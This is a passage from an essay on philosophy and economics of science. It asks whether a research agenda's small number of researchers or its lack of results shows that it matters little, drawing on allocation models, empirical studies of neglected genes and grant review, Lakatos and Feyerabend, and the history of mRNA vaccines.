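With the numbers above and 100 people in total, this becomes 0.02e^(−0.02(100 − n₂)) = 10e^(−n₂), which gives n₂ = 8.05. The equality is only approximate in practice because the number of people must be whole. A ninth person would add 0.002 to problem 2, while a ninety-third would add 0.003 to problem 1.

Now suppose that problem 2 is just as important but extremely hard, with k = 0.0001. The first person to work on it would add only 0.001. The hundredth person on problem 1 adds nearly three times as much, so everybody should work on problem 1. The marginal returns are no longer equal, but this allocation is still the best one, because moving anyone to problem 2 would lower the total. Even if all 100 people worked on problem 2, they would obtain only 1% of its value.

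Other values of k give quite different allocations. In every row of the table, V is 10 for problem 2, and problem 1 stays the same.

| k for problem 2 | Best number of people on problem 2 | Value they obtain, out of 10 | What one more person would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0 | 0 | 0.001 |
| 0.001 | 62 | 0.6 | 0.009 |
| 0.02 | 100 | 8.6 | 0.027 |
| 0.1 | 49 | 9.9 | 0.007 |
| 1 | 8 | 10.0 | 0.002 |

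When the two problems respond equally to work, with k = 0.02 for both, an ideal planner would assign everybody to problem 2, the more important one. People seem to have this case in mind when they expect attention to follow importance. If problem 2 is easier than that, it needs fewer people, and if it is hard enough, it isn't worth anyone's time. The planner would therefore assign few people or none to it at both ends of the table.

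Unimportant problems also get few people, so the headcount alone doesn't distinguish them from important problems that need few. If problem 2 had V = 10 and k = 10, one person would nearly finish it, and the best allocation would give it one. If it had V = 0.01 and k = 1, it would be a thousandth as important, and the best allocation would still give it one.

### Credit and crowding

Researchers competing for credit would choose problems differently from the planner. Suppose that the credit for solving a problem is proportional to its value, that n researchers working on it have a 1 − e^(−kn) chance of solving it, and that each of them is equally likely to get the credit. In the original example, with k = 1 for problem 2, all 100 researchers would then choose problem 2. Each could expect credit worth 0.1 there, an equal share of 10, but only 0.02 by moving to problem 1. Because nobody works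 on problem 1, the field gets a value of 10.0 instead of 10.84.

The difference arises because researchers benefit from winning credit for a discovery even if a colleague would have made it a month later, while the field benefits only from having it a month sooner. In *Winner take all science*, Dynomight makes this point about the race to find the structure of DNA. If James Watson and Francis Crick had never worked on it, Linus Pauling, Rosalind Franklin or somebody else would soon have published the answer, so Watson and Crick's decision to join the race added much less than the discovery's importance suggests.

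So the allocation premise is closer to true in a field where people chase credit than in one that allocates its people perfectly. If researchers crowd onto every important problem they can solve, a nearly empty problem is probably either minor or very hard. A critic who knew that a field worked this way could rule out the possibility that the problem has a small share because it needs only a few people, but would still have to rule out extreme difficulty. With k = 0.0001, for example, credit-seekers would avoid problem 2, as a planner would, even though it is ten times as important as the problem they chose.

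### What a small share would show

In a field that allocates its people well, an agenda's small share is evidence that one more researcher would add no more there than elsewhere, because otherwise somebody would already have moved to it. When an observer knows only that an agenda is small, the claim that one more researcher would add little is the least supported conclusion. It becomes the best supported once the observer also knows that the field allocates its people well.

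Even in a well-run field, the small agendas that people do work on are about as good a choice for a newcomer as the large ones, and only an agenda with nobody on it may be clearly worse. In the original example, the next person would add 0.002 to problem 2, which has 8 researchers, or 0.003 to problem 1, which has 92. Both figures are tiny beside the 6.3 that the first person added to problem 2. The case for seeking out neglected problems therefore depends on the field being imperfectly run, or on the newcomer valuing something that the field does not.

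An outsider also can't tell from the share how important the researchers think the problem is. All 100 people in the example, including the 92 who work on problem 1, could think that problem 2 is ten times as important. An outsider who wants to follow Lewis and defer to the experts should therefore ask them which problem matters more, because counting how many work on each could suggest the opposite of what they believe.

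A good allocation can also go out of date quickly. If a new instrument made work on the hard version of problem 2 ten times as productive, raising k from 0.0001 to 0.001, the best number of people on it would rise from 0 to 62. Something like this seems to have happened in 1984, when physicists moved into string theory because of one calculation. The importance of a quantum theory of gravity had not changed, but many more people could now see a way to work on it.

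## Why attention and importance come apart

In the models of Kitcher and Strevens, scientists know how promising each project is and can join any of them. Most real scientists need a grant first, so an agenda's share depends partly on what reviewers think of it. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research in the United States, funds fewer than one in six applications. Applicants abandon between a third and a half of the projects that funders reject.

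In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) cite these figures and report an experiment on how reviewers treat new ideas. They took over part of a real grant competition on hormonal diseases at an American medical school. Each of 142 researchers received 15 of the 150 proposals at random and scored them out of 10, without knowing who had written them. The team measured a proposal's novelty as the fraction of possible pairs of its keywords that had never appeared together in the medical literature.

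They estimated that the most novel proposal would score 2.7 points lower than the least novel, after adjusting for topic, the author's record and features such as the number of references. Nearly all of the penalty fell on the most novel fifth. Among the more conventional proposals, slightly more novelty raised the score.

Boudreau and colleagues could randomize who read a proposal but not how novel it was, and they concede that very novel ideas may simply be worse on average. The penalty also rests on only 689 of the 2,130 scores, and without the adjustments it shrinks to a quarter of a point, which could easily be chance. An earlier version of the study, summarized by the Innovation Growth Lab, gave a more modest estimate. A typical (one standard deviation) increase in novelty lowered a proposal's expected rank by 4.5 percentile points, or about seven places out of 150. An agenda could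 lose some of its grants this way, but the effect is too small to explain why almost nobody would work on an important one.

### Genes that nobody studies

Human genetics is one of the few fields with a list of everything it could be studying. More than a third of protein-coding genes have almost no literature, according to *Functionally Enigmatic Genes*, a study of genes active in the brain.

In *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*, Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues (2018) used 430 physical, chemical and biological features, such as a gene's length and how much of its protein certain cells contain, to predict how many papers each gene had. The predicted and actual rankings had a correlation of 0.64, where 1 is a perfect match, and 15 of the features did almost as well as all 430. Researchers had long suspected that these 15 affect how easily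 traditional laboratory methods can detect a gene. When the team added the number of papers on the corresponding genes in animals and other organisms, the correlation rose to 0.87. The 16% of genes that scientists had reported on by 1991 still accounted for 49% of the literature in 2015.

Stoeger and colleagues tested whether heavily studied genes are also the important ones. They used two signs of importance that don't depend on how many people have studied a gene: whether humans tolerate the loss of a working copy, and whether genome-wide surveys link the gene to a disease or other trait. The most-studied genes were three to five times more likely to show these signs, but they received about 13 times as much attention as the least-studied.

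The first figure supports the critic, since a little-studied gene is less likely to be important. The second is weaker evidence against the field than it seems, because even an ideal planner would not assign researchers in proportion to importance. A defender of the field can add that biologists were right to start with genes that are easy to detect, because those genes are easier to make progress on.

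The persistence of this pattern is harder to defend. Data that could help a biologist plan an experiment already exist for 83% of the genes that have never had a full paper. NIH spending also follows the old pattern. The researchers could predict a gene's funding fairly well from its physical features and the history of work on its animal counterparts (a correlation of 0.70). Adding everything known about the gene's links to disease raised the correlation only to 0.73.

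*Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline* (Richardson, Tejedor Navarro and colleagues, 2024) found that neglected genes drop out when researchers choose which results to highlight. The team collected 148 studies that had each measured the activity of thousands of genes at once. The studies had detected changes in 18,295 genes, but their titles and abstracts named only 161, and those 161 were far better studied than the rest. Some selection was unavoidable, since 18,295 is most of the genes humans have and many of the changes must be trivial. But of the numerical characteristics that the team compared across four types of experiment, the number of earlier papers on a gene best predicted whether researchers would highlight it.

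The researchers behind these studies had little reason to fear that nobody would read about an obscure gene. Since 2001, papers on less popular genes have typically received more citations than papers on popular ones, although Richardson and colleagues found no clear difference either way for the large surveys. Researchers kept favoring popular genes even during the pandemic. *COVID-19 research risks ignoring important host genes due to pre-established research patterns* reports that genes linked to the disease by genome-wide data had so far gone unstudied if they were not already popular before the pandemic.

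### When a leading scientist dies

The physicist Max Planck remarked that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, tested a version of this on 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active. They compared the small subfields where these scientists had worked with similar subfields whose eminent scientists had survived.

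After a star died, the star's former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield, relative to the comparison subfields, and everyone else published 8.6% more. Among the papers by non-collaborators, those in the top 1% by citations increased the most, by about 38%, while the least-cited did not increase. The newcomers worked on the subfield's central topics but drew on a different literature and mostly came from other fields.

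The star's death did not change the merits of the newcomers' ideas, so something else had been keeping the newcomers out. Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that stars had used their power over grants and journals to block rivals. They think the prospect of challenging a leading figure was enough to deter people. The star's close collaborators could still limit entry afterwards, and fewer outsiders entered where those collaborators had influence over funding or publication.

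The total number of papers in a subfield rose by only about 5%, with a margin of error that includes zero. A star's presence therefore seems to affect which approach people take to a problem more than how many people work on it. An agenda is one approach among several, so its share can be low because of who leads the field. But 8.6% is a modest effect, and the researchers warn against applying the result to fields organized differently from the life sciences, such as pure mathematics.

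### What economists would rather study

Even if nobody deterred or penalized anyone, the number of researchers on each topic would reflect researchers' views about what is worth studying. For *What's Worth Knowing?*, Andre and Falk (2025) surveyed nearly 8,000 academic economists around the world and asked half of them to divide 100 points among 19 broad topics, according to how much of the discipline's work should go to each. Their answers varied widely, and they favoured their own topics. An economist who had published only on one topic would on average give it about 10 points more than one who had never published on it. A large agenda therefore has many people who think it important partly because they work on it.

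When Andre and Falk averaged these answers, the ranking of topics was similar to the ranking by actual publications, with a correlation of 0.76. This is some of the best evidence *for* the allocation premise, at least for topics as broad as finance or public economics. Economists disagreed with the actual allocation mainly about how large the shares should be. They wanted less work on the largest topics and more on many of the small ones, and would have cut finance's share by nearly 10 percentage points.

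The gap was wider for styles of research. In a follow-up survey, Andre and Falk asked 1,136 economists to guess what their colleagues had said and to report which kinds of paper they found easier to publish in leading journals.

| Proposed change | Economists who want it | Average guess at that figure | Economists who find the opposite kind of paper easier to publish well |
|---|---|---|---|
| More important questions, even with less certainty about cause and effect | 56% | 32% | 62% |
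| More use of other disciplines | 79% | 41% | 59% |
| More disruptive research | 67% | 37% | 63% |

Of the economists, 80% also said that publishing well was central to their choice of topic. Many of them may therefore be avoiding work that most of their colleagues would welcome, even though editors at the leading journals wanted much the same changes as everybody else. If so, the small amount of such work is a very misleading sign of what the profession thinks of it.

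Only about 15% of the economists invited to the main survey took part, and dissatisfied economists may have been more likely to reply. Respondents could also say they favour disruptive research without giving anything up. The last column shows what economists believe about publishing, and nobody has measured whether those beliefs are correct.

The largest gap in the table, between 79% and 41%, concerns work that crosses disciplines. A young researcher whose problem lies between economics and biology has to find a job in one department or the other, where colleagues will judge the work by the journals they know. Some problems have no obvious department, so they will have a small share of every field. A critic who finds few people working on such a problem in economics, biology and political science does not have three separate reasons to dismiss it, because each discipline could have left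 it to the others.

### Inadequate equilibria

Andre and Falk suggest that economics may be stuck in a "bad equilibrium", in which each person does the sensible thing given what the others are doing, but the result is worse than most of them want. Eliezer Yudkowsky's book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) describes three general ways this happens. The people who make a decision may gain nothing from making it well. Somebody may know better but be unable to convince them. Or a better arrangement may exist, but reaching it would require several groups to change at once.

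Yudkowsky accepts the comparison between science and a market, but asks what participants compete for. If researchers compete for publications and citations, few easy publications will be left, but there may still be cheap ways to help people that would bring a researcher no credit. One of his examples is winter depression, for which doctors recommend sitting in front of a bright lamp. His partner had tried this without success. He could find no study of far more light, so he filled their home with bulbs, and reports that it helped.

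Critics object that this reasoning can be used to justify overconfidence. The three failures are so common that anyone with a rejected theory can find one in the field that rejected it, and cranks routinely do. Lewis thinks such people should defer to the experts. Yudkowsky replies, in part, that he seldom claims to know better than all the experts. In another of his examples, the Bank of Japan's monetary policy, he sided with economists who criticized the bank.

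The objection is right that a field's dysfunction gives only limited support to a small agenda. Even if a supporter proved that importance has no effect on how much attention agendas get, a small agenda's chance of mattering greatly in the hypothetical field of 1,000 agendas would only rise from 2.8% to the base rate of 5%. It would go no higher because the same dysfunction would have kept worthless agendas small too. A supporter who wants to be more confident than that needs evidence about the agenda itself. Yudkowsky had some for the lamps, though one person's improvement is weak evidence.

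### Counting heads and counting judgements

Many researchers who stay away from an agenda will have done so only because they noticed that others had, which economists call an information cascade. Anyone who argues from the agenda's small share that it matters little is wrongly assuming that each of these researchers judged it.

Suppose researchers decide one after another whether to join an agenda. Each has private evidence that is right two times out of three, and can see what earlier researchers chose but not their evidence. A researcher whose information is evenly balanced follows her own evidence. If the first two researchers stay away, the third should too, even if her own evidence favours the agenda, because their two pieces of evidence outweigh her one. The fourth researcher therefore learns nothing new from her choice and is in the same position, as is everyone after that. If the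 first two choose differently, their evidence cancels out and the process starts again with the next pair.

So the first pair to agree decides for everybody. Both members of a pair are right with probability 4/9 and both are wrong with probability 1/9, so a cascade is wrong 20% of the time. If 101 researchers had judged independently, their majority would have been wrong less than 0.1% of the time. A unanimous crowd at the end of a cascade provides only as much evidence as two independent judgements, however many people it contains.

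The philosopher Alvin Goldman proved a more general result. In *Experts* (2001), he asks how much a second expert's agreement should add to the first's. Let H be some claim, such as "this agenda matters little", and let X and Y be the events that the first and second experts believe it. The likelihood ratio for both beliefs together is

P(X | H) / P(X | not H) × P(Y | X, H) / P(Y | X, not H)

The first fraction is the evidence from the first expert alone. The second is the probability that the second expert agrees when the first is right, divided by the probability that the second agrees when the first is wrong. If the second expert would agree 80% of the time in either case, the fraction is 0.8/0.8, or 1, and the agreement adds nothing. Goldman's extreme case is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. But even an expert who agrees only 40% of the time adds nothing if that rate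 is the same whether the first expert is right or wrong.

If the second expert would agree 80% of the time when the first is right and 40% when the first is wrong, the second fraction is 2, and the agreement doubles the strength of the evidence. Goldman describes two ways this can happen. The second expert may have reached the belief by a separate route, such as a different experiment, or may have listened to the first expert's reasons, looked for objections and found that the objections failed.

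*When experts disagree* (2006) replies that dependent opinions can sometimes add evidence, and that Goldman's proof rests on an illegitimate assumption. People choose whom to follow, so a student who picked a teacher for her good record provides some evidence that the teacher is reliable, even if the student now believes everything she says. Goldman's formula can account for this, because such a student is less likely to follow a teacher who gets things wrong. But it means that the agreement of real followers usually adds some evidence.

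Goldman thinks outsiders can often assume some independence among scientists, who are used to criticizing one another, and that near-unanimous agreement may then deserve weight. When opinion is more evenly divided, he would not side with the larger group just because it is larger, since a smaller group whose members are more reliable and more independent can provide stronger evidence.

### Considered rejection and inattention

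Whether an agenda's small share of a field is evidence that it matters little depends largely on why other researchers don't work on it. An agenda can have just thirty people because experts examined the idea and rejected it for reasons they can state, or because they never examined it.

The hypothetical field can show how much this matters. It had 880 small agendas, 25 of which mattered greatly. Suppose experts never examined 40% of the important small agendas and 40% of the unimportant ones. Suppose also that they examined and rejected the rest, with good but imperfect judgement.

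| Why the agenda is small | Among the 50 that matter greatly | Among the other 950 | Likelihood ratio | Chance that it matters greatly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts rejected it | 5 | 475 | 0.2 | 1.0% |
| Experts never examined it | 20 | 380 | 1 | 5% |
| Either (all small agendas) | 25 | 855 | 0.56 | 2.8% |

The 2.8% is an average over small agendas that experts rejected and small agendas that they did not, and the two groups are very different. All of the evidence against small agendas comes from the first group. A critic who knows only that an agenda is small doesn't know which group it belongs to, and could judge it much better by finding out whether experts rejected it.

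Suppose the critic learns why experts rejected the agenda. If they have a proof that its method cannot work, the proof settles the matter. If their reason was a mistake, the rejection becomes much weaker evidence and the agenda's chance moves back towards 5%. In either case, the agenda's size adds little further evidence. A sound reason can also stop applying later, for instance when faster computers make an impractical method workable.

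An outsider who cannot judge the reasons for dismissing an agenda may still want to know how many experts checked them independently, but the agenda's size is a poor guide to that number. Among the people who dismissed a thirty-person agenda, the number who first read its work carefully could be zero, five or five hundred.

Real cases are often mixed, and a rejection counts as evidence against an agenda only if it is based on something that bears on the agenda's merits. The grant reviewers read every proposal they scored, so a low score was a considered rejection, even if they were too hard on novelty. The neglected genes look much more like a case of inattention, because whether a gene appears in titles and abstracts closely follows its past popularity. The outsiders who stayed out of a star scientist's subfield may have thought hard about entering, but the star's death would not have changed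 their minds if they had objected to the science. Many economists avoid kinds of work that they say they approve of.

### Reasons that experts do not write down

A defender of the argument can reply that the lack of a published refutation proves little. Journals rarely publish papers on why the author decided not to pursue an idea, and an experienced researcher may see that something won't work without being able to explain why. A commenter on the blog post *False majorities* argues that a view shared by experts deserves more weight than an outsider's intuition even when the experts defend it with conflicting arguments, because study has probably improved the intuitions behind it.

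Boudreau and colleagues' experiment gives this reply some support. Reviewers whose own research was closest to a proposal's subject scored it about one point lower than those whose research was furthest from it. Proposals were assigned to reviewers at random, so the difference must come from the reviewers and not from the proposals. The researchers think that specialists notice more flaws, and they found signs that specialists were also better at telling the strongest proposals apart. If so, an outsider who finds an agenda attractive may be missing problems that are obvious to specialists. But the specialists in the experiment had read the proposals, so their unwritten reasons don't support colleagues who never looked at the work they dismiss.

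The simplest way to check whether specialists have unwritten reasons for avoiding an agenda is to ask several of them separately what would go wrong if somebody pursued it. If they describe the same flaw in their own words, the reason probably exists. If each gives a different answer, or describes the agenda in a way that people working on it would not recognize, they have probably inferred its faults from its reputation. People who used to work on the agenda and left are especially worth asking, because they have certainly examined it. The grant-maker Holden Karnofsky applied a test of this kind to the early case for AI alignment.

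Goldman suggests that an outsider who cannot judge the arguments can still watch how the two sides argue. If one side repeatedly answers the other's objections and the other cannot do the same, that is some evidence that the first side has more expertise. He warns that a quick and polished speaker can give the same impression without knowing more.

Track records are harder to fake. Goldman points out that an ordinary person in 2000 could not check a prediction of an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone standing there on that day could. Specialists who dismiss small agendas without giving reasons could likewise write down what each agenda will fail to achieve, and by when. If their predictions usually come true, their unexplained judgements deserve trust. Checking the predictions takes years, so this test is more useful in a field that has already dismissed many agendas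 and has its old predictions on record than in one where the first such agenda has just appeared.

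## What a lack of results so far can show

Critics who cannot find out why experts avoid an agenda can instead judge it by its results. If it has produced little, they conclude that it matters little. This seems fairer than counting the researchers who work on it, because it is based on the work rather than its popularity.

But a lack of results is evidence about a method, and critics often use it to judge how much the problem matters. Researchers' decades of failure to make a good malaria vaccine showed that the vaccine was hard to make, not that malaria was a minor disease.

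Duerr and Fischer (2025), in *Rationally warranted promise*, separate these questions by treating the choice of what to work on as an investment. A project's expected gain depends on the value and likelihood of its possible outcomes, and researchers have to weigh that gain against the cost. Suppose one project has a 1% chance of a result worth 1,000, and another, equally expensive, has a 50% chance of a result worth 20. Both have an expected gain of 10. If the first project has failed so far, we should lower the 1% but not the 1,000.

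Some projects are informative whatever they find. Duerr and Fischer give the example of the Large Hadron Collider, from which physicists expected to learn a great deal whether it found the Higgs boson or ruled it out. Few research agendas are guaranteed to be this informative, but one that has ruled out several plausible approaches has achieved something, even if it has no positive results.

### Progressing and degenerating programmes

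The philosopher Imre Lakatos wanted to distinguish research that has run into difficulty from research that is making no progress. Dropping every theory as soon as one of its predictions failed would have ended some of the best science. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), astronomers knew for decades that Mercury's orbit did not fit Newton's theory, and Lakatos thought they were right to keep the theory until Einstein offered a better one. Copernicus's theory that the Earth moves around the Sun also implied that the nearest stars should appear to shift slightly over the year. Nobody detected the shift until 1838, nearly three centuries after he published the theory.

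Lakatos therefore judged a whole sequence of theories, which he called a research programme. The theories share a hard core of claims, such as Newton's laws, that researchers agree not to give up. When a prediction fails, they instead adjust the auxiliary assumptions around that core. If a planet strays from its expected path, for example, they look for another body whose gravity could be pulling it.

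A programme is progressing if these adjustments lead to new predictions and some of them come true. Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to predict when a comet would return, and it did. A programme is degenerating if its new predictions keep failing, or if it only explains facts after the event. Lakatos's example was Marxism, which predicted that the first socialist revolution would happen in the most industrially developed society. It happened in Russia instead, and Marxists devised an explanation afterwards.

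This test doesn't depend on size, because a large programme can degenerate while publishing thousands of papers, and a small one can progress with a handful of confirmed predictions. The 2015 blog post attacking loop quantum gravity complained that the programme's conferences had listed the same subtopics for ten or twenty years, in effect accusing it of degenerating. Unchanged subtopics are weak evidence of that, because researchers can still make progress on them.

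Young research programmes should be given more time to produce results. In *Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, Lakatos describes how the theory that heat is the motion of atoms lagged behind a rival for decades, until in 1905 it explained the random movement of tiny particles in a fluid. He concluded that scientists should not discard a new programme just because it has not yet overtaken a powerful rival. He thought they should shelter it "for a while" if its results would count as progress had the rival not existed.

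### How long is a while?

Lakatos never said how long to wait, and the philosopher Paul Feyerabend thought this ruined the proposal. In an essay in Lakatos and Musgrave's *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge*, Feyerabend argued that Lakatos's standards have practical force only with a time limit, since what looks like degeneration may be the start of a long advance. But he thought any limit would be arbitrary, asking "if you are permitted to wait, why not wait a little longer?", and supporters of a failing agenda can ask the same question every year.

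Lakatos replied that Feyerabend had confused judging a programme with telling people what to do. He held that scientists may rationally stay with a degenerating programme, even after a rival has overtaken it, as long as they admit its poor record, because "what is irrational is to deceive oneself about the risk."

This reply works well for an individual scientist who is willing to take the risk. It helps a funder less, because a funder has to choose which programmes to support. Lakatos wrote that research foundations should refuse money to degenerating programmes and that journal editors should refuse their papers. Feyerabend's objection then applies again, because a programme that might have recovered is unlikely to do so without money or publications.

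For example, in 1974 Lakatos's associate Peter Urbach argued, with Lakatos's encouragement, that the programme explaining group differences in IQ by environment was degenerating compared with its rival, which explained them by heredity. In 1987 James Flynn published evidence of huge gains in IQ from one generation to the next, far too fast for genetic change to explain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that this put the environmental programme in the lead. A funder who followed Lakatos's advice in 1974 would have stopped funding that programme thirteen years before Flynn's evidence appeared. The encyclopedia describes Feyerabend's objection as still an open problem for Lakatos's account.

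### Accepting a theory and pursuing it

The philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished between accepting a theory and pursuing it. Accepting a theory, or treating it as if it were true, requires evidence that it is right, while pursuing it requires only a reason to think the work will be worthwhile. Duerr and Fischer note that scientists often have to decide whether to pursue a theory before there is any evidence, because the purpose of the work is to produce that evidence. A lack of results is therefore a much better reason not to accept an agenda's claims than to stop the research.

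Laudan also proposed that scientists may rationally pursue a research tradition if its ability to solve problems is improving faster than that of its rivals, according to the summary in von Eckardt's (1990) *Some Remarks on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Rationality*. A newcomer that has solved few problems in total can pass this test if it is improving quickly. Von Eckardt criticizes the proposal, paying particular attention to whether cognitive science was worth pursuing.

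Counting an agenda's results without counting its researchers puts small agendas at a disadvantage. Suppose ten people solve two problems a year, while a thousand people on a rival agenda solve fifty. The rival is progressing 25 times as fast, but each member of the small group is solving four times as many problems. Somebody deciding where to work should care more about the rate per person. The fair unit for judging a record is therefore the researcher-year, or one researcher working full time for one year. By that measure, a twenty-year wait for results from two people is only as long as a wait of about a month for results from 500, since each group does 40 researcher-years of work in that time.

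### The arithmetic of failure

Suppose that a promising agenda yields one breakthrough per 200 researcher-years on average. If every researcher-year has the same chance of success, whatever happened in the others, the chance of no breakthrough after T researcher-years is

P(none) = e^(−T/200)

The chance of no breakthrough is e^(−0.2), or 82%, after 40 researcher-years, and e^(−10), or about 1 in 22,000, after 2,000. So a promising agenda that few people have tried will usually have produced no breakthrough, while one that hundreds of people have worked on for years will almost certainly have produced at least one.

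Suppose that an observer initially gives an agenda a 20% chance of being promising, and that an unpromising agenda never yields a breakthrough.

| Researcher-years without a breakthrough | Chance of this if the agenda is promising | Chance that the agenda is promising | Chance that the next researcher-year brings a breakthrough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 20% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 40 | 82% | 17% | 1 in 1,200 |
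| 200 | 37% | 8.4% | 1 in 2,400 |
| 600 | 5% | 1.2% | 1 in 16,000 |
| 2,000 | 0.005% | 0.001% | 1 in 18 million |

The last column partly answers Feyerabend's question. Each researcher-year without a breakthrough makes the next one a slightly worse bet, but waiting doesn't become irrational at any particular moment. A funder can stop when the same money would achieve more elsewhere, which depends on the importance of the problem as well as the method's record. After 600 unsuccessful researcher-years, a breakthrough would have to be about 16 times as valuable for the next researcher-year to be as good a bet as the first.

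The model also shows how wrong it is to count an agenda's small size and its lack of success as separate evidence against it. In the hypothetical field of 1,000 agendas, 50 mattered greatly and 25 of those were small. Suppose these 50 are promising in the sense above, the other 950 never yield a breakthrough, and each small agenda has received 40 researcher-years of work and each large one 2,000. Then about 20 of the 25 small important agendas have no breakthrough yet, while all 25 of the large important ones almost certainly have one.

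Across the whole field, 41% of the important agendas and 100% of the others therefore have no breakthrough, a likelihood ratio of 0.41. The ratio for small size was 0.56. Counting the agendas directly gives a small agenda without a breakthrough a 2.3% chance of mattering greatly. A critic who multiplies the two ratios gets only 1.2%, because the 0.41 includes large agendas, for which the lack of a breakthrough is much stronger evidence against importance. Among small agendas the ratio is 0.82, so learning that one has had no breakthrough should lower its chance only from 2.8% to 2.3%.

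### Where the model could mislead

In practice, researcher-years don't all have the same chance of producing a breakthrough. If the first 100 go into building instruments, the lack of a breakthrough after 40 is no evidence against the agenda. The same is true if the method needs a critical mass of people that it has never had. But if researchers try the easiest and most promising ideas first, early failure is stronger evidence than the model implies. And 500 people who all try the same idea make far fewer than 500 independent attempts.

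The model also assumes a known rate of success for promising agendas. Suppose instead that half of promising agendas yield a breakthrough per 200 researcher-years and the other half yield one per 2,000. The chance of no breakthrough after 40 researcher-years rises only from 82% to 90%, but after 2,000 researcher-years it rises from 1 in 22,000 to 18%. We can therefore be much more confident that failure is weak evidence against a barely tried agenda than that it is decisive evidence against a large one. Long failure does rule out quick success, but a slow method may still be worth pursuing if the problem is important enough.

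Counting results smaller than a breakthrough, such as a prototype that works in simple cases or a prediction that comes true, changes the estimate most. Suppose a promising agenda produces one of these every 10 researcher-years on average, and an unpromising one every 40. The chance of seeing none in 40 researcher-years is 1.8% for a promising agenda and 37% for an unpromising one. The likelihood ratio is about 0.05, so an observer who initially gave the agenda a 20% chance of being promising should now give it 1.2%. Under these assumptions, 40 researcher-years without even a small result are as strong evidence against the agenda as 600 without a breakthrough.

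Critics of a small group can fairly ask for intermediate results, as Holden Karnofsky did when he asked an early AI alignment organization for impressive achievements. To make this a good test, they have to show that a promising agenda of that size would probably have produced such results by now and that a poor one probably would not. Papers fail the second condition because almost any funded group can write them. Naming the expected results in advance also helps, because afterwards supporters can usually find something to call progress and critics can usually call it trivial.

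### Messenger RNA before 2005

The history of messenger RNA, or mRNA, shows how hard these judgements are. This molecule carries instructions from a cell's DNA to the machinery that makes proteins. If doctors could deliver laboratory-made mRNA into a patient's cells, the cells would produce the protein it encoded, such as a missing hormone or a piece of a virus that would train the immune system. The biochemist Katalin Karikó took up the idea at the University of Pennsylvania around 1990. She spent years failing to win grants for it, and in 1995 the university demoted her.

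She was not starting from nothing, and other groups were working on mRNA too.

| Year | What researchers showed |
|---|---|
| 1989 | Cells in a dish make a protein from laboratory-made mRNA delivered in fatty droplets |
| 1990 | Mouse muscle makes a protein after an injection of mRNA |
| 1992 | mRNA for a missing hormone relieves a rare disorder in rats for a few days |
| 1993 | mRNA for an influenza protein prompts mice to make immune cells that attack infected cells |
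| 2000 | mRNA sets off an inflammatory reaction in human immune cells |
| 2005 | Chemically altered mRNA avoids most of that reaction |
| 2008 | Altered mRNA also produces much more protein |

Most accounts of the refusals come from Karikó and her colleagues, so the reviewers' side is less well documented. According to these accounts, reviewers doubted that a molecule as fragile as mRNA could become a drug. It breaks down quickly, and many gene therapy researchers preferred DNA, which lasts longer. The drug company Merck tested mRNA as an influenza vaccine in mice in the early 1990s, then gave it up because it doubted that manufacturing would be feasible at a reasonable cost. Merck had considered mRNA before rejecting it, and the difficulties were real.

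Merck and Karikó could also both have been right, because they wanted different things. Šešelja, Kosolosky and Straßer point out in *The Rationality of Scientific Reasoning in the Context of Pursuit* that pursuing something is rational only relative to a set of goals, and distinguish practical goals from the goal of gaining knowledge. A company that wanted a vaccine to sell within a few years had good reason to leave, while a biochemist who wanted to find out whether the obstacles were permanent had good reason to stay.

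The inflammation looked like one of the worst obstacles. Karikó and the immunologist Drew Weissman noticed that transfer RNA, another kind of RNA, did not cause it. Transfer RNA contains many chemically altered building blocks, so they made RNA with similar alterations and added it to human immune cells. In 2005 they reported that several of these alterations, including replacing the building block uridine with the closely related pseudouridine, greatly reduced the reaction.

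Until then, a sceptic could reasonably suspect that the body would always react against foreign mRNA, but now the reaction had a known chemical remedy. The result attracted little attention at first. Researchers still needed a good way to get mRNA into cells, and much of the solution came from groups developing tiny fatty particles to carry other RNA drugs. The two mRNA vaccines that succeeded against COVID-19 in 2020 used both advances and were about 95% effective in their main trials. A third, from the German company CureVac, used unaltered mRNA and was only 48% effective, though it also had a lower dose and faced newer variants of the virus. Karikó and Weissman won the Nobel Prize in 2023.

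In 2004, a reasonable judge could have concluded that the problem was important, since a way to make cells produce a chosen protein would have uses across medicine. There was no mRNA drug yet, but this was weak evidence against the method. Nobody seems to have counted the researcher-years spent on it, but if the total had been 200, even a method that yields one breakthrough per 200 researcher-years on average would have had a 37% chance of producing none. The intermediate results were encouraging, particularly the early ones. Within four years, researchers had gone from cells in a dish to an effect on a disease in animals, which is roughly what Lakatos's idea of progress would look like in a technology. Researchers later discovered that mRNA caused inflammation, which counted against the method.

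The judge should not have accepted that mRNA would make good medicines, and could reasonably have thought it more likely to fail. Its later success doesn't prove that reviewers were wrong to rank other proposals higher. They would have had the same evidence if the inflammation had turned out to be impossible to prevent, and few people would now remember the case. But the evidence did not justify dismissing the whole agenda, because nobody had shown that the obstacles were permanent, and a funder could have paid for a direct test of the inflammation problem for far less than the cost of developing a drug. The 2005 paper had four authors, and its main experiments used cells in dishes.

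## How often neglected work turns out to matter

Supporters of small agendas like to cite Katalin Karikó, whose story is well known because mRNA vaccines worked, and Gregor Mendel, whose discoveries about inheritance in plants went largely unrecognized for 34 years. Someone who spent a decade on a molecule that never became a drug is unlikely to be written about, so a collection of such stories leaves out most of the failures. Judging the prospects of neglected work from famous successes is survivorship bias, which means treating the cases that passed through a filter as if they were all the cases that entered it.

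People who evaluate research have to deal with this bias. Van Raan (2004), in *Sleeping Beauties in science*, reports that scientists under evaluation have claimed on quite a few occasions that their papers would go unnoticed for a while because they were ahead of their time. He calls this the Mendel syndrome. Some of these scientists may be right, but to judge how likely that is, an evaluator needs to know how often ignored work later turns out to matter.

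### Making the list first

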